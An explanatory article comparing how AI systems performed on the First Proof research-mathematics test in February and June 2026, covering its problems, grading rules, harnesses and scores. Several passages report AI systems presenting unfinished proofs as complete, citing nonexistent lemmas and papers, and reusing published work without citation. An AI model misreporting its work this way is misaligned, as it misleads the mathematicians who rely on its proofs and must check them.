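# AI performance on the first and second First Proof batches compared

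## What First Proof tests

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test whether AI systems can prove mathematical statements without human help. The mathematicians have already proved each statement themselves but keep their proofs private until the test ends. They released a first batch of ten problems on 5 February 2026 as an open experiment, and ran four AI systems on a second batch of ten in late May and early June.

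The February and June results are hard to compare because the size of the improvement depends on which February systems are the baseline. In February, the best publicly available models solved two of the ten problems when the organisers tested them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the same ten with their own systems, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported five solved by OpenAI and six by Google DeepMind, though experts disagreed about one of the six. The top score in June went to ProofCouncil, a program that a team from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University built around a public OpenAI model. The team's own paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six of ten. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one other problem because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, and in *First Proof Second Batch* the organisers, Abouzaid, Srivastava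 and colleagues (2026), find it plausible that it would otherwise have solved that one too, for a total of seven. June's reported six equals Google DeepMind's February score and is three times the score of the public models.

### Research-level problems

"Research-level" has a fairly narrow meaning here. In *First Proof*, the paper that launched the project, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that had come up naturally in a mathematician's own work, that the mathematician had since solved, and whose answers had never been made public, whether online or in a talk. The proofs also had to be short, at about five pages in the first batch and at most eight in the second. The organisers attributed the page limit to the technical limitations of the AI systems then on the market, and acknowledged that it meant many of the problems would not make a publishable paper by themselves.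 Most are lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a bigger one. Larry Guth of MIT, for example, drew his second-batch problem from an unpublished paper from his postdoc years. It was the first of three new steps in that paper and took him about two weeks of part-time work.

Some of the problems take a page of definitions to state. One that does not came from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zürich, also for the second batch. Take non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that add up to 1. For each weight toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and let $v_i$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The total weight of the heads is $\sum w_i v_i$, and its average value is exactly $p$. For which $p$ does the inequality

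$$\Pr\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i v_i \ge p\right] \ge p$$

hold, whatever the weights? The contributors suspect that it holds for every $p$ up to 1/3. Their own proof reaches only as far as $p = 10^{-46}$, and it gets there by way of a connection to a conjecture in combinatorics that is almost 40 years old and still only partly resolved.

Keeping the proofs private matters because a language model has learned from an enormous quantity of text and may also search the web during the test. If a proof appears in that material, the model might answer correctly just by retrieving it. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* mentions an earlier case in which a proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a disguised literature search result. Using problems whose solutions have never been public prevents the easiest form of retrieval.

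Keeping the proofs secret limits memorised answers but does not rule out borrowed ones. Martin Hairer, who contributed a problem to the first batch, had at some point put a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage, and OpenAI's public model cited the sketch as though it were a full proof. A model can also take most of its method from a published proof of a related result. The amount of borrowing therefore has to be judged separately for each problem.

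Secrecy also limits the number of problems. The organisers cannot reuse a problem once they have published it, and they estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. Each batch therefore has only ten problems, so a single problem moves a score by ten percentage points. In February the organisers gave the small number of questions as one reason not to call their list a benchmark, but they do call the second batch a benchmark, and it also has ten questions.

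First Proof's answers are proofs, so people have to grade them. FrontierMath, a well-known collection of several hundred research-style problems that OpenAI funded, asks for a number or a formula, which a computer can check. Two correct proofs of the same statement may have nothing in common, and a wrong proof may read well for pages. On the coin problem, ProofCouncil proved the inequality for $p = 1/k$ with any whole number $k$, and for $p = 2/k$ with $k$ at least 6, a family that the graders thought was new. It did not notice the link to the old conjecture. An answer key could not have settled whether that was enough to pass, so three specialists had to read the proof and decide, and they passed it. Abouzaid told Scientific American that the first batch showed how difficult such checking can be. AI systems make mistakes that a person fluent in the same vocabulary would not, and they may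 cite a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or leave the crucial error deep inside a tedious calculation.

### The aim, and what the test leaves out

The organisers say they want to give mathematicians and the public accurate information about what AI systems can do in mathematical research. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the original eleven organisers, complained to Scientific American that nearly all the papers about people using language models came from the companies that make the models: "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement." Another reason, according to Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, is that mathematicians should be able to tell young people what the field will look like in a few years.

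In the February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues divide a mathematician's work into choosing questions, building the theories and definitions in which those questions make sense, and finding and proving the answers. First Proof tests only the last of these, because it is the easiest to specify and measure. The paper's example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a kind of dynamics to explain how they change. A perfect score on First Proof would not show whether an AI system could do what Thurston or Hamilton did.

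Nor would it show that the system could not. The organisers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, so for now the evidence is anecdotal. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote a candidate problem for the second batch, describes a junior colleague at the preparatory workshop who gave the models several recent papers from his field and asked for follow-up questions. One of the questions would make a paper if somebody answered it. In *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months and found one of them really good.

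### Organisers, calendar and money

According to Moskowitz, Abouzaid and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin conceived the project, then invited Srivastava and Lauren Williams of Harvard to develop it with them. Seven more mathematicians signed the first paper: Hairer, Spielman, Andrew Blumberg, Joe Kileel, Tamara Kolda, Paul Nelson and Shmuel Weinberger. Ten of the eleven supplied one problem each. For the second batch, the four founders acted as editors and took all ten problems from other people. A new non-profit, the First Proof Foundation, oversaw the process.

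| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | The organisers meet at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing |
| 5 February 2026 | They publish the ten first-batch problems and post encrypted answers |
| 13 February | They release the answers |
| 14 March | They announce the second batch |
| 28 May to 1 June | They run four AI systems on the second batch |
| 4 to 8 June | Expert referees and the editors grade the solutions |
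| 10 June | They publish the problems, solutions, referee reports and verdicts |

A third batch followed in October 2026, and First Proof (2026) plans the next for the first half of January 2027.

The first batch had no funding, apart from the Simons Institute's hospitality for the December meeting. The second needed money, mainly because experts had to grade it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund gave grants. Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations, and one from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, was pending when the results came out. The organisers had asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering for the test, which is an uncomfortable arrangement. Under their rules, company money may fund creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including a modest research payment to each referee, but may not pay the editors or the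 foundation's directors. The organisers sought separate money from foundations to test systems from non-commercial teams.

OpenAI helped to fund the grading of a test in which it had an entry. Anthropic also gave money but entered nothing in June. The main safeguard was blind grading. Referees saw each solution under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The problem contributors also promised to take no job or consulting work with an AI company between March and September 2026. The referee reports and the systems' logs are public, so an outsider who suspects a generous mark can read the proof.

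### Models, harnesses and one shot

"Model" here means a large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The second batch admitted only public models, meaning those that anyone willing to pay could use on 28 May 2026, the first day of testing. OpenAI's five and Google DeepMind's six in February came from internal systems that the companies ran themselves and that outsiders could not use in the same form.

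A harness is software around a model that splits a problem into steps, sends the model many queries, checks the responses and requests corrections. According to First Proof, the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In June, the harness ProofCouncil mainly called ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and it also consulted a lighter OpenAI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Much of the benefit of a harness is persistence. A bare model tends to give up on a hard problem or invent something, and in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid describes the harness as a way to make it keep working. The boundary between model and harness is blurry, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is itself, according to the same article, several models inside a framework that outsiders cannot see.

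One-shot means that the system receives the problem once and gets no further human input before it answers, so a mathematician cannot steer it towards a proof with hints. One-shot testing does not restrict how the system works or how much computing it uses. In June each system had 24 hours for the ten problems, and the organisers did not limit how much text it could generate. In their failed one-shot attempts at Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used about \$10 of computing and ProofCouncil used \$951.

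### The four verdicts

In the second batch two or three specialists in the relevant field refereed each solution, from a pool of thirty. The editors then read the reports and settled on one of four verdicts, which they borrowed from the way journals handle papers:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors, which the author could readily correct.
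- *Major revisions*: the execution of the strategy has a flaw that would take significant work to address.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The top two count as a pass, and a system that passes has "solved" the second-batch problem. The border between minor and major revisions therefore determines whether a solution passes, and some referees asked the editors where it lay. The editors answered that when a solution contains a mathematical error or gap, the revisions are minor if the referee is confident enough that a mathematician who knows the area would fix it that the referee wouldn't need to see the correction. If the referee would want to see it, the revisions are major and the solution fails. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, failed this test. One referee thought the approach was correct but estimated that an expert would need between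 two days and a week to rewrite the argument.

A second instruction made the grading more lenient. Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2, in discrete geometry, passed even though it never cited a published paper that it followed line by line in places, reusing its terminology and even its labels B, T, D and H. The paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. The referees also passed a proof on Problem 7, from a harness built at UCLA, that they agreed was correct but not fit to publish.

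A pass therefore means that the mathematics is right or very nearly so. *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), a page from Harvard CMSA, which hosted the referees, describes the second verdict more generously as "publishable with minor revisions". The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), nine of whose authors worked on the UCLA harness, more accurately warns that the verdict alone does not make a solution ready for publication.

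None of this applied to the first batch in February, which the organisers did not grade. The counts of five and six are the conclusions of mathematicians who read the proofs and argued about them online.

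## What AI systems solved in the first batch

*Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) lists OpenAI's solutions to five of the ten February problems as probably right. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) credits Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, with solving six. Only Problems 5, 9 and 10 appear on both lists, so if every claim holds, the two systems together solved eight of the ten.

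First Proof numbers the problems in each batch from 1 to 10, so Problem 2 below is a different problem from June's Problem 2. The brackets in the Aletheia column show the number of experts who judged the answer correct out of the number consulted.

| Problem | Subject | Public models, tested by the organisers | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Not solved | Not claimed | No answer |
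| 2 | Representation theory | Not solved | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct (unanimous) |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not solved | Not claimed | No answer |
| 4 | Polynomials with real roots | Not solved | Likely correct | No answer |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Right theorem, incomplete proof | Likely correct | Correct (unanimous) |
| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Not solved | Likely correct | No answer |
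| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Not solved | Not claimed | Correct (3 of 3) |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Right start, gap in proof | Not claimed | Correct (5 of 7) |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Solved | Likely correct | Correct (4 of 4) |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Solved | Likely correct | Correct (2 of 2) |

### The organisers' tests of public models

On 4 and 5 February, just before releasing the problems, the organisers gave them to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Abouzaid and colleagues print the two prompts they used. In one, they told the model that this was a research-level question whose answer might not be on the internet, and asked for a rigorous and complete solution in LaTeX, written to the standards of the mathematical literature. The other was almost identical, except that they told the model to reason its way to an answer without searching the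 web. The mathematician who contributed each problem then commented on the best answer.

Two of the ten contributors were satisfied with an AI answer to their problem. Joe Kileel judged the best answer to Problem 9 essentially correct. The problem asks for polynomial equations that detect whether the scaling factors in a large array of numbers have a simple product form. The model found the same equations as Kileel and used a different argument to prove that they work, though Kileel had already published a closely related theorem. Other answers wrongly stated that no such equations exist. Tamara Kolda accepted an answer to Problem 10, and she recalls in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both models solved it.

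Some answers failed because they addressed an easier question. Problem 2 asks for one function $W$ that works for every representation $\pi$ of a certain kind. Several answers chose a new $W$ for each $\pi$, which mathematicians already know how to do. In Problem 3, Lauren Williams wanted a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, whose long-run behaviour follows a given formula. She ruled out chains that use the formula to set the probabilities of moving between states. The best answer gave such a chain anyway, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any formula.

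Other answers were wrong. Those to Problem 7 depended on a lemma that Shmuel Weinberger refuted with a very simple counterexample, a straight line shifted along itself. Only one answer to Problem 4 attempted the general case, and Nikhil Srivastava wrote that the sequence of its closing steps "did not make sense to me". Some answers to Problem 1 reached a false conclusion by valid reasoning from a false premise about the problem's random field.

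The AI systems came closer to solving Problems 5 and 8. Andrew Blumberg found that the best answers to Problem 5 stated essentially the right theorem and that their proofs followed the same earlier paper as his own, but with some details sketched or garbled. Other runs cited lemmas that do not exist, and one cited a paper that does not exist. Mohammed Abouzaid thought the errors on Problem 8 could be repaired with a lot of computation.

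Two correct solutions out of ten was roughly what some observers had expected. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that he had expected two or three clearly correct ones from public models.

### Problem 10: a better method than the author's

Problem 10, from data analysis, concerns a three-dimensional table of numbers, such as patients by genes by days, in which most of the entries are missing. Analysts approximate such a table as a sum of $r$ simple patterns, which they use to fill the gaps. They adjust the patterns along one dimension at a time. If that dimension has length $n$, each adjustment requires solving $nr$ linear equations in $nr$ unknowns, which takes a standard solver about $n^3r^3$ operations.

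Kolda asked how to do this faster with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. Each pass multiplies the system's matrix by a table of numbers the size of the current guess. The matrix is enormous but highly structured, so the method's speed depends on how efficiently one can do the multiplication without writing the matrix out.

For example, one of Aletheia's answers involves multiplying a table $V$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns, where the data has $q$ known entries.

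1. Multiply $V$ by an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ that encodes how smooth the patterns should be. This takes about $n^2r$ operations.
2. Work out what the result predicts for the $q$ known entries, and skip all the missing ones. This takes about $qr$.
3. Add those predictions back up into a table of the original size (another $qr$) and multiply by $K$ again (another $n^2r$).

The computation per pass therefore grows like $n^2r + qr$. Feng and colleagues estimate that it grows like $qnr$ for Kolda's own solution. Another Aletheia answer needs less computation per pass than either, because it condenses the known data before the passes begin. Its computation per pass grows like $n^2r + nr^2$, which does not depend on $q$. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff got the same bound from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling several answers and asking the model to compare and combine the best two.

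With $n = 100$, $r = 10$ and $q = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, a standard solver needs a billion operations in total. Each pass takes ten million operations with Kolda's method, and 200,000 and 110,000 with the two Aletheia methods.

The public models' best answer in the organisers' own test also required less computation than Kolda's solution. Kolda wrote that it contained an insight she had not yet seen, though it was obvious in hindsight. Knowing that language models often resurface existing work, she searched for the technique by name and found the main idea in a 2016 paper that the model had not cited. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the idea itself or absorbed it from that paper or another. Kolda still called the answer a good solution apart from the missing citations, and planned to borrow from it with better attribution.

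### OpenAI's internal model

OpenAI used a model that it was still training to reason rigorously for many hours at a stretch. James Lee, a researcher at the company, tried it on the problems over the first weekend, and it solved Problems 9 and 10, which the public models could also solve. Training continued during the week, and by Lee's account the model solved at least three more. It solved Problem 6 first and Problem 4 two days later. The five answers therefore come from several versions of the model.

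OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time on 14 February, just as the organisers released their answers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the attempts, those at Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were likely to be correct. Howlett reported the same day that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February OpenAI withdrew its claim to Problem 2, citing the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. It kept its claims to the other five and said that several of the remaining attempts were still under review.

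ChatGPT 5.2 Pro came close to a correct proof of Problem 2. In its best attempt, described by Paul Nelson, who contributed the problem, the model found a suitable $W$ and reduced the problem, as Nelson's own proof does, to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then tried to choose a second function $V$ that would make the integrand constant, which is impossible in general. Aletheia arrived at the same integral, but its proof supposes that the integral is zero for every $V$ in a family and uses Fourier analysis to derive a contradiction. Feng and colleagues had to tidy up only two citations in Aletheia's proof.

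OpenAI's staff helped their model more than a one-shot test would allow. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. They passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. They later devised a way to prompt the model without human intervention, but had tried it on only one of the proofs when they reported it.

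*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports a consensus among mathematicians that at least two of the five, OpenAI's proofs of Problems 4 and 6, are correct. The paper uses proofs of known status to test an automatic proof checker. It counts OpenAI's proof of Problem 2 as flawed, and its test set leaves out OpenAI's answers to 5, 9 and 10. Problems 4 and 6 matter most for OpenAI's score because neither the public models nor Aletheia solved them.

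### Problem 6: light sets in graphs

Daniel Spielman's problem is about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Give each vertex $v$ a height $x_v$, and add up the squared differences in height across all the edges:

$$\sum_{uv \in E} (x_u - x_v)^2.$$

A set $S$ of vertices is $\epsilon$-light if the same quantity, added up over only the edges with both ends in $S$, is at most $\epsilon$ times the full sum for every choice of heights. Spielman asked whether there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every graph with $n$ vertices has, for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$-light set of at least $c\epsilon n$ vertices.

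A set with no edges inside it is automatically light, because its sum is zero. Such sets are easy to find when a graph has few edges. The hard case is a graph with many edges. If every vertex is joined to every other, a light set of two or more vertices can have at most $\epsilon n$ of them, so no guarantee can be much better than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the vertices. The problem asks, in effect, whether this complete graph is the worst case, up to a constant factor. The constant cannot be more than 1/2, because in a graph made of separate pairs of joined vertices, a light set can contain at most one vertex from each pair, even when $\epsilon$ is just below 1.

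The answer is yes. Spielman's own proof gives a light set of at least $\epsilon n/42$ vertices, or at least 100 vertices in a graph of 42,000 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

Neither public model solved the problem. Gemini 3.0 Deep Think presented its answer as a proof, but after some correct statements its explanation of how to finish was very vague, and Spielman doubted that anyone could turn the answer into a correct argument. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer the question, but it gave a correct proof that the constant, if it exists, is at most 1/2.

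OpenAI's internal model found a proof, but with a hint. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, quotes the prompt in its research round-up *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026): "Try using a BSS barrier type argument." The initials stand for Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, two of whom are First Proof organisers. Their barrier method builds an object one piece at a time while keeping the eigenvalues of a matrix on the right side of a moving limit. The model was also told that it would have to think hard about the set-up and the induction.

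How much the hint detracts from the result depends on where it came from. Anthropic argues that the hint narrows the search considerably, and that executing a well-hinted strategy is different from solving the problem. That seems right if a mathematician at OpenAI recognised the tool and supplied it. But OpenAI says its staff suggested retrying strategies from the model's earlier attempts, in which case the model may have had the idea first. A full transcript would show where the idea came from.

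### How Aletheia produced its answers

Google DeepMind's team pasted each problem into Aletheia exactly as the organisers had written it. Aletheia's Generator drafts a proof and its Verifier checks it, and they repeat this until a draft passes or time runs out. The team then prompted Gemini 3 Deep Think to act as a referee for a top journal and judge each draft that passed as correct, wrong or fixable. If the verdict was fixable, the model had to write out a corrected version, which happened twice. Nobody edited the mathematics, and the team did not ask Aletheia to clarify passages they could not follow.

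Aletheia A used the same base model as the February release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Aletheia B used a Gemini base model from January. Both answered the same six problems. In their final verdicts, the experts judged A correct on four (2, 5, 9 and 10) and B correct on five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10). The published score of six takes the better answer to each problem, and the team acknowledge using their own expertise to choose which answer to put forward.

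Neither version gave a final answer on Problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. Aletheia either returned "No solution found" or ran out of time, except that B drafted an answer to Problem 3, which the refereeing prompt filtered out. Feng and colleagues designed the system to hold back like this because experts have little time to check proofs. The team suspect that many mathematicians would accept getting fewer answers if they could trust them more. The experts still rejected three of the twelve answers that got through the filter. One of those, B's answer to Problem 5, used an outdated definition of a central term.

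The six problems took very different amounts of computation, but each took more than the team's earlier success on a problem of Paul Erdős. Problem 7 took about ten times more than anything the team had seen before.

### Who judged Aletheia's answers

The team asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, and consulted more when the experts felt unsure. Some of the mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google. The team counted a solution as "correct" if it was publishable after minor revisions, within the normal range of peer review. Two to four experts judged each of five problems and were unanimous, but the experts on Problem 8 were not.

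Problem 8 concerns a surface in four-dimensional space, built from flat pieces that satisfy a geometric condition called Lagrangian, with exactly four pieces meeting at each corner. The problem is to determine whether one can always smooth such a surface while preserving the condition. Smoothing a single corner takes only some linear algebra, and both the public models and Aletheia managed it. The hard part is joining the smoothed corners along the edges between them, which is where Abouzaid had found the errors in the public models' proofs.

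Three outside specialists approved Aletheia B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team looked for more opinions and ended up with seven, from four specialists in symplectic geometry and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five called the proof correct. One specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field called it incomplete because the joining step needed more detail. None of the seven said the argument contained an error, but they disagreed about how much a proof may leave to the reader. Most, including some who called the proof correct, found parts of it vague.

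All three experts who quickly read Aletheia A's proof of the same problem called it correct. On a closer reading, one of them found gaps and arguably errors, and the team downgraded the proof to inadequate. Quick approval, even from three experts, is evidently weak evidence that a proof like this is correct.

Weinberger listed Problem 7 as open in a 2023 book, and later solved it with two colleagues. It asks whether a certain kind of symmetry group containing an element of order two can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point. Aletheia B's answer arrived late, and the team did not have enough expertise available to check it. When they emailed their results to the organisers on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline, they guessed that this answer was wrong and credited Aletheia with only five problems. Three experts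 later judged it correct.

Its argument is by contradiction. If such a manifold existed, a finite cover of it would map onto a corresponding space built from the group. This map would have a degree, a whole number that counts, with signs, how many times one space wraps around the other. The element of order two would force the degree to be even, but a deep theorem of Gennadi Kasparov would force it to be 1 or −1, so the manifold cannot exist. Aletheia A's failed proof used a rule about Euler characteristics that holds only under further assumptions, and Weinberger had found the same mistake in the public models' attempts.

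Sun also treats nine Aletheia answers, covering all six problems, as correct, but took those verdicts from Google DeepMind's own study, so they are not independent confirmation. Sun's automatic checker verified six of the nine but not B's answer to Problem 7 or either answer to Problem 10. Sun attributes the checker's failures to assumptions that specialists make without stating them. In Problem 10, for instance, the definition allows a matrix with zeros on its diagonal, but the proofs divide by the diagonal entries.

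### Problems 1 and 3

Neither company counts the remaining two problems as solved. Martin Hairer's Problem 1 concerns a random field from quantum field theory in three dimensions. The problem is to determine whether adding a fixed smooth function to the field changes which events have probability zero. It does, but the question is delicate because three is the borderline dimension. Hairer also warns of a tempting heuristic that gives the right answer through faulty reasoning.

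Problem 3 has one claimed solution from outside the big companies' official efforts. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report that they "AI-solved" Problems 3 and 10, and describe both proofs as still under audit. They name no outside experts who had checked the work, so their claim is weaker evidence than the company results. They also prompted the models many times rather than once, either to look for new strategies or to attack a supposed proof. The models accepted their own arguments far too readily, but could find bugs in proofs of problems they could not solve. So the team had one model dissect and rewrite every step, and another audit the rewrite.

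During one of Armstrong and colleagues' runs, a model's literature search found a very recent write-up of a theorem suspiciously close to the one it needed. They suspected that it came from another competitor in the challenge, which the organisers' encryption of their own answers could not have prevented. From then on, they told the models not to use any reference dated 2026.

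## What AI systems solved in the second batch

ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems in June. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) solved five each, and Momus, a harness from Princeton, solved one. Abouzaid and colleagues publish the editors' verdict on every solution, with passes in bold.

| Problem | Subject | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
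|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | Reject |
| 3 | Discrete probability | **Minor revisions** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Random differential equations | **Essentially flawless** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
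| 6 | Lattice theory | No answer | **Essentially flawless** | **Essentially flawless** | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | **Essentially flawless** | **Minor revisions** | **Essentially flawless** | **Minor revisions** |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | Reject |
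| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |
| Passes | | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, five of them as essentially flawless. The editors asked for major revisions on three and rejected 19. Seven problems have at least one passing solution. On Problems 8 and 10 the best verdict was major revisions, and on Problem 4 the editors rejected all four attempts.

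UCLA's harness and ChatGPT solved the same five problems. ProofCouncil solved all of those except Problem 6, and was the only system to solve Problems 3 and 5.

All four systems solved Problem 7. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed it, describes a way to build a shape out of points, segments, squares and higher-dimensional cubes, and asks whether the shape is always contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point without tearing. Each system found a counterexample. ProofCouncil showed that its example is a sphere, a stronger result than the others obtained.

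Problem 9 has more than one right answer. It asks for a combinatorial interpretation of certain whole numbers, that is, a collection of objects that the numbers count. ProofCouncil, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT each found a different interpretation, and none matched the one that the contributors, Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer, had found. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best of the AI answers and thought it simpler but less natural than the human one.

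Some of the success came from carrying out laborious work. Abouzaid told Scientific American that in one case the AI carried out a strategy that the problem's contributors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

### The four systems

The organisers ran every system themselves, each on a fresh cloud computer. Each system read one file containing all ten problems and had to write a separate solution of at most 12 pages for each problem. According to Moskowitz, the people running the tests knew the systems only as A, B, C and D. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the rule that models must be public excluded Google's Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

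**ChatGPT 5.5 Pro** had no outside harness. Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI supplied a single prompt, and the organisers used it for all ten problems at the model's highest reasoning setting. The prompt requires a complete and rigorous proof, with each intermediate statement either proved or carefully cited. It also includes instructions to work very hard and not to return without a complete proof. This leaves the model no option to report failure, which may partly explain why ChatGPT presented its answers to Problems 4 and 5 as finished proofs when it had not solved them.

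**ProofCouncil** runs several copies of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in different roles. *ProofCouncil* describes the procedure:

1. An "author" writes a proof, using web search and code where they help. It keeps research notes and a list of references in separate files, so that it can pick up later where it left off.
2. A "critic" reads the files and reports gaps and errors.
3. The author may put a question to a council made up of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which answer without seeing one another's replies. It may also ask a separate agent to do calculations in specialist mathematical software.
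4. The author revises the proof and the cycle repeats. Every three rounds the harness replaces the critic with a fresh one that has no memory of earlier drafts.
5. The harness accepts the proof once the author declares it ready and a fresh critic also approves it. Otherwise it carries on until it runs out of rounds, money or time.

On Problem 10, a critic with memory of the earlier drafts approved the proof in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. The referees later agreed with the fresh critic. On Problem 8, however, a critic approved a proof that the editors rejected.

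The ETH team had tuned the system on 30 open problems submitted by mathematicians, mostly at ETH. The mathematicians have given feedback on 21 of the answers and judged five to be complete solutions. Two other answers solved an easier problem than the mathematician had intended. The critic is unlikely to catch that kind of mistake because it interprets the question the same way as the author.

**The UCLA Moonshot Harness** also uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model. Its team of 14 has six principal investigators, including the mathematician Terence Tao. UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* lists the same six as winners of one of eight research grants chosen from 125 proposals.

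**Momus**, by Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton, is the only one of the four with a Google base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its single pass may understate what it can do, because a fault corrupted the run. Its makers reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or a race condition, a bug in which parts of a program finish in an unexpected order. One sign was a "Disclaimer" that the controlling program had inserted into some outputs.

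A timeout might explain the answer to Problem 9, which is labeled at the start as only a partial solution but mostly reads as if it were complete. It is a less likely explanation for the answers to Problems 1 and 8, which contain attempted proofs of false statements, or for the answer to Problem 10, which uses an invented definition of the central concept. Without a clean rerun, Momus's score is weak evidence about how Gemini compares with ChatGPT as a base model.

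### Problem 6 and the disputed counts

Problem 6, by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, starts with a tree, which is a connected network without loops, and gives each vertex a whole number as its weight. One can add and subtract vertices to form combinations such as $u + 2v$, and multiply the combinations according to these rules:

$$u \cdot u = \text{weight of } u, \qquad u \cdot v = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if an edge joins } u \text{ and } v, \\ 0 & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

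A vertex is irreducible if it is not a sum $a + b$ of non-zero combinations with $a \cdot b \ge 0$. The task is to prove that the tree contains an irreducible vertex if every non-zero combination has a positive product with itself and exactly one vertex has a weight smaller than its number of edges.

ChatGPT and UCLA's harness both proved it, and the referees found no mathematical errors in either proof. ProofCouncil produced nothing because errors from OpenAI's servers continued past its time limit.

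The editors credit ProofCouncil with a likely seventh pass because it used the same base model as ChatGPT's entry and did at least as well on each of the other nine problems. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because a harness can do worse than its base model. UCLA's harness also runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and it got worse verdicts than plain ChatGPT on Problems 7 and 10.

The official scores, six for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT, count a retry for ChatGPT but not for ProofCouncil. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, which Abouzaid and colleagues mention in a footnote about running times. Counting a retry for both systems would probably have made the scores seven and five, and counting no retries would presumably have made them six and four.

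This probably explains the ranges in the press. Scientific American reported that ProofCouncil solved "six or seven" problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "four to five", and attributed the uncertainty to answers close to the passing threshold. But the editors settled on one verdict for each solution, and ChatGPT received five passes. The paper *ProofCouncil* counts only four because it leaves Problem 6 out of its analysis and considers the remaining nine.

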